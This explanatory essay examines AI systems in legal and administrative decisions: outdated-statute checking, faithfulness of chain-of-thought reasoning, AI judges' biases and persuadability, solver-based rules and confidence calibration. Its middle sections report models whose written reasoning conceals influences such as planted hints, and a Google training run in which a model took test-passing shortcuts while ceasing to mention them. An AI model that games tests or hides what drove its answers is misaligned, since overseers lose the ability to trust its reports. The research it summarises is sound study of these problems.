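A small change in a law's wording can change the answer to a legal question. Akarajaradwong and colleagues give an example from Thailand's Bankruptcy Act. Section 116 originally protected good-faith buyers from the effects of "the two preceding sections", but a 1999 amendment limited the protection to section 115. This removed the protection for buyers whose purchases a court cancelled under section 114. By contrast, an amendment to the divorce rules replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" but did not change the answer to the test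 question.

A court often has to apply the law as it stood on an earlier date, so the newest text can also be the wrong one to check against. Researchers examined 156,650 Thai decisions and found that about half cite law that has since changed. They gave 13 models the correct sections for each question, once in the version the court applied and once in today's version. Using today's text lowered the average score on a ten-point scale by 0.45 where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, and by 0.79 where the law had been repealed. But after a rule change, the score for citing the right section numbers fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A checker that compares only section numbers will therefore rarely detect that the wrong version was used.

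One remedy is the chain of official acts that de Martim wants search tools to show for each provision. Software that stores those acts can work out from them what applied on a given day. Suppose the time limit in the late appeal has this history:

| Act | Passed | Takes effect | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Act | 2015 | 1 January 2016 | 21 days |
| First amendment | October 2022 | 1 January 2023 | 28 days |
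| Second amendment | February 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 60 days |

A similarity search for "time limit for appeals" could return any of the three. If the refusal letter is dated 3 March 2026, software that follows the chain applies each change that had taken effect by then and arrives at the 28-day limit. Parliament had already passed the 60-day limit, but it was not yet in force, so the software needs the date each act takes effect as well as the date it was passed. An appeal made after 48 days is therefore late, though it would be in time under the 60-day limit.

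Some questions still need a lawyer, such as whether the second amendment covers appeals already under way, or whether a later act conflicts with an earlier one without expressly repealing it. De Martim argues that software should flag a possible implied repeal for a person instead of resolving it silently.

An incomplete record of which documents have been replaced can be worse than no record. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with technical standards for the internet, which replace one another much as statutes do. They asked four AI checkers whether answers relied on a document that a newer one had replaced. Given a complete record of replacements, the checkers caught nearly every outdated citation, but so would a simple lookup. They then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that 24 outdated documents appeared to be in force.

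| Checker | Caught from the two documents alone | Caught with the incomplete record as well |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The models could detect that a newer document had replaced the old one, but they mostly approved the answer when the record showed no replacement. Warning them that the record was incomplete led three of the four models to catch most of the errors they had missed because of it, but it also brought back false alarms about documents that a newer one had only updated. It would be safer to run the lookup and the text comparison separately, and have a person examine any case where they disagree.

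Building the chain with a language model is risky too. Shah and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models wrote out the amended text of statutes and got it exactly right for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. Newer models may do better, but once someone has correctly recorded an instruction such as "replace 21 with 28", ordinary software can apply it the same way every time.

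### Will better models remove the problem?

The case for optimism about invented citations has become stronger during 2026. The best models almost never invent Thai statutes. Charlotin's quarterly count of new cases has begun to fall, which casts some doubt on Liu and colleagues' June claim that filings with invented citations were growing steadily. People who use the leading models with a good search tool will probably see few invented citations.

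Two of the researchers' other arguments are stronger. One is that newer models put more citations into each document, so the amount of checking grows even as the error rate falls. If one citation in 1,000 is invented, a document with 40 citations has about a 4% chance of containing at least one invented citation. An office that issues 1,000 such documents a year would send out about 39 with invented citations.

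The cited cases are also getting more obscure. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case it cited had more than 500 later citations, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o model. A less famous case may suit the argument better, but a judge is less likely to know it, and free databases are less likely to have it.

The other argument is about access to the law, which a better model cannot fix by itself. Anyone may copy an American judicial opinion, but the federal courts' own system charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search. CourtListener is free but incomplete, and it does not show whether later courts have overruled a case. Official page numbers often come from commercial publishers, and about a fifth of the opinions that the checking agents opened had no usable text or no page numbers. These gaps explain much of the agents' trouble with wrong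 page citations, which a clerk with a Westlaw subscription could check in a minute.

Checking a citation is hardest for people without a lawyer, who are more likely to rely on a chatbot and less likely to subscribe to a legal database. That difficulty is partly a policy choice. Canada's law societies fund CanLII, a free database with nearly complete coverage of court judgments since 2001. So an Ontario tribunal could say in 2025 that finding out whether an AI-cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

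## Does an AI system's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

The reasoning in an AI-drafted decision may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer, even if every source exists and supports the sentence that cites it. Many models now write out a series of steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm might first work out that the third side is 13 cm, then add the three sides to get 30 cm.

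The written steps can affect the answer, because a model computes each new fragment of text from everything before it. Once it has written "13 cm", for example, it can use that number in the next step. But the wording of the question, any remarks that came with it and patterns from training also affect the answer, and nothing ensures that the model mentions the ones that mattered. An official who reads five steps towards refusing a benefit can't tell from the text alone whether those steps led to the refusal.

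In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out what faithful reasoning requires. Each step has to matter, so that changing it could change the answer. The answer has to depend on the steps rather than on an unstated factor. The text also has to include every important influence on the answer, though not every internal calculation. They look for sound logic too, but accept that a model can reason badly and that a faithful account would then show the bad reasoning.

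### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a hint to the question. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. Then they ask again with an addition such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the answer changes to C, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the professor. If the reasoning gives only other grounds for C, it has left out something that changed the answer.

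In a 2023 version of the test, described by Barez and colleagues, researchers put the correct option in the same position in every example question. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

Anthropic's researchers ran similar tests on newer models in 2025. They put an explicit answer in the prompt and checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged it. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, about 39%.

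Anthropic also traced the calculations inside its models. In one example, a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a stored pattern for numbers of about that size. It got the right answer, but when asked how, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one, and didn't mention the stored pattern.

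An official can unintentionally hint at the answer they expect, for example by telling the model, "This looks like a refusal to me, please draft the reasons." The resulting letter will probably discuss the claimant's savings or late forms and leave out the official's remark.

### Does leaving out a hint make the reasoning false?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test is too harsh. A model carries out a huge number of steps simultaneously, and any readable account has to leave most of them out. An account that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete without being false.

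They first repeated the usual test on three small models. In at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning didn't mention the hint. They then replaced all the reasoning in those cases with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have been contributing to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of the settings they tried, and in up to 60% in one. They also found that a hint can act through the reasoning. For example, the professor's opinion may lead the model to write arguments for C, and those arguments then lead it to choose C.

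This is a good reason not to dismiss all written reasoning as having no effect on the answer. It is less reassuring for a court or an agency, because the reasoning may leave out the influence that matters legally. If the official's remark led to the arguments, and the arguments led to the refusal, the claimant still needs to know about the remark.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that models are more likely to mention a hint at least once if they get more attempts at the same question. When the hint was a sentence about a professor, one model had a roughly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its answers would reach that figure (1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89), and an official normally reads only one answer. More attempts also made little difference when the hint was in the prompt's formatting or metadata.

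Other tests of DeepSeek-R1 gave very different results. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that it described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the extra training in reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which the same model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Training in reasoning seems to help, but the rate depends so heavily on the hint that no single percentage describes a model. These models are also old by now, so a buyer can't use the figures to judge a current product.

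Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it on ordinary test questions, for instance by checking whether a model gave the same answer to two questions that contradict each other. Models trained to reason did better than others but were not entirely faithful. Sometimes a careful reader can see the problem. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then uses "the hypotenuse length of 13" in its sum and gets the right total. The written steps cannot have produced that total, because following them gives a different one.

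Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but they think a smaller amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous where people rely on the written reasoning. They don't recommend hiding it, because it helps people communicate with a model and monitor it, but they advise running a separate test before treating it as an explanation.

### Google's accidental penalty

An accident at Google suggests that the obvious remedy, training models not to write about improper reasons, can make their reasoning look better and their conduct worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task properly, such as by writing code that passes the automatic tests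 but doesn't otherwise work.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often related terms appeared, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

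In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The effect appeared in one small run that was not part of any product, which shows that it can happen but not how common it is in the models that courts and agencies use.

The same thing could happen to a vendor that trains a benefits model never to write about a claimant's nationality. The model's reasoning might stop mentioning nationality while its decisions continue to depend on it. To find out, the agency would have to change only the nationality in a set of files and compare the model's decisions before and after.

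### Changing the facts of a legal case

Psychologists and lawyers have long run experiments of this kind on people. They alter one detail that should not matter and see whether the decision changes, so they do not have to rely on people's own explanations.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that other researchers had already put to 31 US federal judges. An international tribunal had convicted a military chief of aiding war crimes by supporting another army. The appeal turned on whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. The experiment varied two things:

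- **Precedent.** Half the participants received an earlier ruling that required this proof, which pointed towards overturning the conviction. The other half received a ruling that did not.
- **Sympathy.** The defendant was either a man who regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or one who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal.

The judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant and gave the precedent little weight. GPT-4o followed the precedent, and sympathy made no difference to its decisions. Law students in the same experiment behaved much more like GPT-4o than like the judges.

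In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) asked GPT-5 to decide which state's law applied to a car accident case. The driver owed an injured passenger $750,000 for pain and suffering under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped the sum at $250,000. They varied where the crash happened, which party was more sympathetic, and whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming courts apply the law of the place of the accident. South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Posner and Saran took to be the state where both people lived.

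GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time. The 61 federal judges who had decided the same case did so 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Sympathy did not affect the choices of either GPT-5 or the judges. Another leading model, Gemini 3 Pro, also made no errors, while some older models did slightly worse than the judges.

These are strong results for the models because their decisions changed when the law did, which is better evidence that the law mattered than written legal reasoning would be. But both cases had an answer that the designers regarded as correct. Posner and Saran point out that South Dakota's standard leaves room for discretion, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been defensible. They also ask whether judges who depart from a rule to avoid an unjust result are making a mistake.

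Models do less well when weighing evidence. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) used simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each had a passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence, and the researchers varied which came first. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10 in 720 trials. The researchers compared the models' ratings with those of people in an earlier study, who included Polish judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers.

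| Average guilt rating | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One rating, after all the evidence** | | | |
| Incriminating evidence first | 3.54 | 4.79 | 4.54 |
| Incriminating evidence last | 4.77 | 5.02 | 5.38 |
| **An extra rating halfway through** | | | |
| Incriminating evidence first | 4.24 | 4.75 | 4.00 |
| Incriminating evidence last | 6.04 | 5.35 | 5.77 |

The evidence was identical in all four rows, but people and both models gave higher ratings when the incriminating part came last. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o or in people. Asking for a rating halfway through made the effect larger in all three. If an agency has a model screen a file before making a fuller assessment, the screening may therefore change the final result. Instructions to act as a legal expert, to reason carefully or to be ready to justify the rating helped only a little, and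 not consistently.

The models in this experiment gave only a number, so there were no written reasons to check. Even if they had given reasons, the effect of order would be hard to see in them, since the same facts could support a rating of 4 or 5. An agency could detect the effect by running the file in both orders, and could send the file to a person if the results differ.

The quality of the lawyers' arguments affects AI judges too. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) describes an experiment with David Lillis, a computer scientist, using cases that had divided appeal judges in Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States. Four language models of varying ability wrote arguments for each side, and the researchers assigned these at random, so that a strong advocate appeared for either party equally often. Other models then decided the cases, 24,000 times in all. The stronger of two advocates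 typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the model that acted as judge, compared with the 50% expected if the choice of advocate made no difference. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time.

Suttle worries that AI judges are too easily persuaded, which would favour whoever can afford the best advocate. The 90% figure supports that worry, although judges should respond to better legal arguments, and reasonable judges had disagreed on these cases. The win rates alone don't show whether the AI judges were persuaded by good arguments or good writing. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) examines that question. The experiment also didn't include human judges, so it doesn't show whether they would have been harder to persuade.

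Someone reading a judgment can't easily detect persuadability. The reasons would set out the winning side's arguments and explain why they were better, and all of this might be true, but the reader would not learn that the other side would have won with a different advocate. Some models also change their answer when nothing in the case changes. Posner and Saran cite a study of three older models in which some gave inconsistent answers to up to half of a set of legal questions, even on settings meant to remove random variation.

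### Human judges also write reasons afterwards

The main reply is that people's written reasons are no better at showing how they reached a decision. Judges often form a view of a case before they write the opinion, and the legal realists, an early twentieth-century school of thought, argued that policy and personal quirks influence what judges decide. The judges in the war-crimes experiment fit that account. They could not properly have cited the defendant's likeability as a ground for acquittal, so an honest description of what influenced them would have looked nothing like a legal opinion. Courts nevertheless accept opinions without investigating the mental process behind them. They ask whether the stated reasons justify the result, and they could ask the same of a text that a model wrote.

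This reply is right about questions of law. Suppose a tribunal rules that the time limit for an appeal runs from the day the refusal letter arrived, not the date printed on it. A higher court can read the regulation, hear both sides and decide for itself. Because everything it needs is in public sources, an argument is no weaker for having come from a chatbot.

The reply is less convincing when the decision depends on weighing evidence. If a claimant swears that a letter never came and the agency produces a postal log, a competent writer can justify believing the claimant because the account was consistent, or the log because it is a routine record made at the time. Those reasons will look adequate even if the order of the papers decided the outcome. Appeals courts usually defer to the first decision-maker on such points, so the evidence may never be weighed again.

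Discretion causes a similar difficulty because it allows more than one lawful outcome. A tribunal that may extend a deadline "for good reason" can lawfully accept or refuse many excuses. Suppose a system decides 200 files that are identical except for the names, half of which suggest one ethnic group and half another. It grants extensions in 60 files from one group and 45 from the other. Each of the 95 refusals might survive an appeal on its own reasons, and only someone who compared the groups would see the bias.

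The comparison with human judges also leaves out two differences. A single model might draft decisions for an entire agency, so its bias could affect many more cases than one judge's would. But an agency can also test a model by giving it the same case under different names, thousands of times, before deciding any real cases. It makes sense to ask for such tests of models even though they wouldn't work on judges, who would probably notice the repeated case.

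### Deriving the decision from encoded rules

In another approach, a separate program makes the decision instead of the language model. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials. A language model translates the trial's entry criteria into logical conditions and extracts the relevant facts from the patient's record. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of conditions can all be true together, then derives the decision.

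The system labels each fact by its source. Observed facts come from the record, and imputed facts come from a stated policy for filling gaps. If neither supplies a value, the fact stays unresolved. The solver then looks for a value that would make the patient eligible and lists it as an assumption. The system also finds the smallest change to the facts that would reverse the decision.

For the late appeal, with its refusal letter of 3 March and registry stamp of 20 April, the encoded rule is

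appeal date − start date ≤ 28 days,

so the appeal is in time only if the start date is 23 March or later. The result depends on how someone encodes the start date:

| Start of the 28 days | Value used | Days elapsed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date on the letter | 3 March, observed | 48 | Late |
| Delivery, with no policy for gaps | Unresolved | 28 or fewer if delivery was on or after 23 March | In time, on that assumption |
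| Delivery, presumed two days after the letter's date | 5 March, imputed | 46 | Late |

The solver makes no mistake in any of these rows. If the regulations count from delivery, the first row is wrong because of an encoding error. The other two rows differ in who bears the risk when the delivery date is unknown. Giving the applicant the benefit of the doubt may be reasonable in a search for suitable trials, but a tribunal has to follow the law on who must prove delivery.

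The facts can also be wrong. If the language model misreads the stamp as 20 March, the solver calculates 17 days and classes the appeal as in time. The paper on VERDICT acknowledges that the guarantee covers the encoded rules and facts, and that the language model can still make errors when it translates the original texts. A language model can also introduce mistakes when it turns the solver's result into prose for the reader. The advantage of the encoded version is that a person can inspect it, find the misread date and run the calculation again.

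Robodebt would also have passed the solver's test, because a solver would correctly derive a debt from an averaged income of A$1,000 a fortnight. But a system that labelled this income as imputed would at least have shown the assumption to the officials and the recipient.

On two collections of patient–trial pairs, one of 552 and one of 363, VERDICT was more accurate than the systems its developers compared it with, including some that had a language model make the whole decision. The result for the larger collection is less certain because GPT-5 supplied the reference answers and a clinician checked only a sample.

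The developers also propose a test that works on any system, which is to change the condition given as decisive and run the case again. Suppose a system refuses someone a benefit, and the reason stated in the letter is that their savings of £18,000 exceed a £16,000 limit. If the system still refuses when only the savings are changed, to £10,000, the stated reason was not the full one.

Solvers can also check reasons that somebody else wrote. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, encoded the rules of CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, and compared them with the explanations agencies gave in 50 disputed cases. Their solver tests whether an explanation is consistent with the rules and the facts of the case. If not, it identifies the provision the explanation conflicts with. It found violations in explanations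 that looked reasonable or complete to human readers.

A failed check means that the letter does not justify the decision, but the decision may still be right. For example, a claimant might have too much income to qualify even though the letter cites the wrong limit. An explanation that passes can be consistent with the rules without proving that they require the result. The researchers also had to reconstruct the letters and facts from published appeal decisions, which could have caused some of the mismatches.

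Solvers are most useful for dates, sums and fixed categories. A rule that allows a late appeal "for good reason" can be encoded as a single yes-or-no condition, but somebody still has to decide whether a week in hospital meets it. If a language model decides that it does, the solver will apply that decision correctly, but the model's written reasons for it may be no more faithful than they would be without the solver.

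## How should a system say how sure it is?

Even if a model's written reasons don't show how it reached an answer, a confidence figure could still be useful. An official with 200 AI-drafted findings and time to check only 40 wants to know which 40 are most likely to be wrong. A figure such as "90% sure" helps only if it matches how often the system is right. Anyone with a set of verified answers can test this without knowing how the model works.

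### Probability, evidence and proof

"How sure are you?" can refer to the chance that a statement is true, the quality of the evidence for it, or whether it meets a legal standard of proof. If the 28 days in the late appeal run from delivery, the appeal is late only if the refusal letter arrived before 23 March. The tribunal might put the chance of that at 80% based on a general statistic about how quickly forwarded letters arrive, or based on a tracking record for this letter that shows delivery on 12 March, with a signature that the applicant disputes. The probability is the same, but the tracking record is better evidence because it concerns this letter.

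A standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. Most civil claims must be shown to be more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts are reluctant to decide a disputed fact about one person from a general statistic alone, even if it gives a probability of 80%, well above the civil threshold. They also rarely translate "reasonable doubt" into a percentage. A system can therefore estimate a probability and describe the evidence, but the court has to decide whether the evidence meets the standard.

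### Two official scales

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists both have rules for separating probability from the quality of evidence. The American intelligence rules followed a well-known failure, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which preceded the 2003 war. The National Intelligence University notes that the estimate used confidence language without explaining it. Congress then required reviews of whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty. The current rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) usually called ICD 203.

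The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses a scale set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

| ICD 203 terms | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
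| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

American analysts call an event with a 60% chance "likely" but climate scientists don't, so a document that uses words like this should also give the percentages. Some common words have no agreed meaning. In a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, published by the CIA, respondents broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" mean, but not on what "possible" means.

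Both bodies rate the evidence separately from the probability. ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. An analyst might write "The group will probably attack this year" and then "We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one informant."

IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", which readers should not treat as probabilities. Under the IPCC's guidance, authors should generally have high confidence before they give a probability for an outcome, and they should not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. For example, a 50% chance of rain based on good forecasts is different from having no forecast.

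The American approach suits a tribunal better, since a tribunal often has to decide on little evidence and can't wait for more research before giving its estimate. But neither scale is easy to apply. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes criticism that IPCC authors used their scale inconsistently and that the distinctions between its parts remain unclear.

### Testing a confidence figure

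Suppose a system gives 100 answers, each with a stated confidence of 90%, and 72 of them are right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 18 percentage points, so it is overconfident. Researchers often sort answers into groups by stated confidence, measure this gap in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. This average is called the expected calibration error.

Another measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. For the system above, it is

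0.72 × (1 − 0.90)² + 0.28 × (0 − 0.90)² = 0.234.

If the system had given 72% for every answer, it would have scored

0.72 × (1 − 0.72)² + 0.28 × (0 − 0.72)² = 0.202.

The difference, about 0.032, is the square of the 18-point gap.

If a system gets 72 of 100 answers right and marks every answer 72% sure, it is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the official choose which answers to check. Another system might mark 60 answers 95% sure and get 57 right, and mark the other 40 answers 37.5% sure and get 15 right. It also gets 72 right and is just as well calibrated, but its Brier score is lower, at 0.122, and 25 of its 28 errors are in the group of 40. An agency therefore needs to test both whether a system's confidence is accurate on average and whether it separates right answers from wrong ones.

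### Five premises at 90%

A conclusion can be doubtful even when each step in the argument for it is likely. Suppose an agency's memo concludes that moving a benefit online will save money this year. The saving depends on five things: the regulation passes, the supplier delivers on time, enough claimants switch, online claims cost less to process, and errors don't increase. If each has a 90% chance and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A memo that calls every step "very likely" might lead a minister to think the conclusion is very likely too.

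The premises may not be independent. Badly built software could delay delivery, discourage claimants and cause errors all at once. If the five premises are each 90% likely, the chance that all of them hold is 90% if they always fail together and 50% if no two ever do. The individual figures alone can't narrow that range, so the memo has to explain how the premises are connected.

Lawyers and philosophers have debated for decades how probability applies to legal proof. A civil claimant usually has to prove each element of a claim, such as negligence and causation, to be more likely than not. If two independent elements are each 60% likely, the claimant has proved both, but the chance that both are true is only 36%. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used this difficulty to argue that legal proof does not follow the ordinary rules of probability.

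If the whole claim had to exceed 50%, the claimant's burden would depend on how many elements the legislature happened to list. With two equally likely, independent elements, each would need about 71%, and with five, about 87%. The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue instead that courts compare whole explanations. The defendant's account also has several uncertain parts, so a claimant's account with a 36% chance of being true can still be the better one.

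That debate is about who should win a lawsuit. A court may be right to find for the claimant element by element, but doing so doesn't change the chance that it has made a mistake. A policy adviser has no such rule to rely on and should report the lower figure for the whole argument. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask IPCC authors to assess the certainty of a finding separately from that of any finding it depends on. The memo could then describe savings as very likely if the software arrives on time, and give the chance of on-time arrival in a separate sentence.

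### Three ways to get a figure from a model

The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested commercial models on a range of tasks and found that, on average, the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy, as it does in people.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the percentage a model gives is itself generated text, so it reflects how people express confidence rather than how often the model is right. These figures can still be useful. In *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), a test on Brazilian university entrance exams, models were right more than 90% of the time when they reported high confidence, and less often as their reported uncertainty rose. But models may know exam material well, which leaves less room for overconfidence, so a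 vendor's good result on exams doesn't show that the model's stated confidence is reliable in housing benefit appeals.

Another method uses the probabilities the model computes for each fragment of text. On a multiple-choice question, software can compare the probabilities for "A", "B" and so on. For a written answer, it can ask the model whether the answer is correct and read the probability of "true". These probabilities can be well calibrated after a model's initial training, but later training may make their calibration worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's charts showing that this happened to GPT-4. *Position* (2026) also cites evidence that further training can make stated confidence less accurate.

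Demir tested this method on legal citations, using four models that return a probability for each option. The models usually gave "none of these" a higher probability when the right description of the cited case was missing. In random pairs of one item missing the right description and one that included it, the first item got the higher "none of these" probability 73% to 89% of the time, depending on the model.

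Demir also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate the probabilities of one of these systems, Jev. The training took about 90 minutes on one workstation and cut the small model's calibration error from 0.504 to 0.025. A court could run such a model without sending files to a vendor. But the model was right only 64% of the time, even though its confidence now closely matched its accuracy.

For longer answers, *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) measures how widely the model's probability is spread over possible next fragments of text at each point. The method records this spread for answers known to be sound, then flags a new answer if its average and highest values are unusual. For example, a date with a dozen plausible continuations would stand out. On general questions, the method worked about as well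 as comparing several answers, which takes much more computing. It requires access to the model's probabilities, and an agency would have to test it on legal text.

The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Even a user who didn't know the date could have seen from the disagreement that the answers were unreliable.

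Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple consistency check on 4,326 factual questions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Each of four leading models answered twice, then judged whether its answers were consistent, and the software withheld the answer if they were not. Errors fell for every model, but so did the number of correct answers. Repeating a question also can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. For example, if its training text mostly contains a repealed 21-day limit, the model may answer "21 days" ten times out of ten.

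Whatever the method, a model's confidence should change with the documents it has. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained models so that their confidence before answering matched their chance of being right with the evidence available. That confidence depended on which evidence was present as well as how much. In the late appeal, adding the tracking record to the file should change the confidence figure, but adding three more copies of the refusal letter should not. An agency can test this by removing a decisive document and running the case again.

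### Do tests teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the way developers grade models makes the models less likely to express uncertainty. They begin with the errors that arise from initial training. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones missing from its training text. In a simplified mathematical setting, they show that if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model is likely to give false birthdays at least 20% of the time after initial training, even if the text contains no errors.

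Later training could teach the model to decline questions it is unsure about, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average, while admitting doubt scores none. A 2025 review of ten popular tests found that nine graded this way. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which declined many questions and made far fewer errors.

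One proposal is to include the scoring rule in the question. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *t* is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should give it. An answer with a 60% chance averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should decline.

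Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether twelve versions of four small open models follow a rule to answer only when their chance of being correct meets a set threshold. With the threshold at 75%, telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference. The models barely responded to the threshold even when given the probability that their answer was correct, so better estimates alone would not have fixed the problem.

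Larger models do better, but still not well. According to Moon, the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined more often as the confidence threshold rose, yet at 75% and 90% each scored worse than if it had declined every question. The wording of the instruction also matters. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the instruction used for several models, to decline below a set confidence, had little effect on Gemma 3 27B until the researchers reworded it. An agency that writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" into its prompt should not assume that the model will apply a 90% threshold.

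It is safer to let ordinary software compare a tested confidence figure with the threshold. Moon's version declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, as it was designed to. But when Moon adjusted the figures using one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, it did worse at a 75% threshold than simply giving the model the option to say "I abstain". The figures need adjusting on questions like those the agency will ask.

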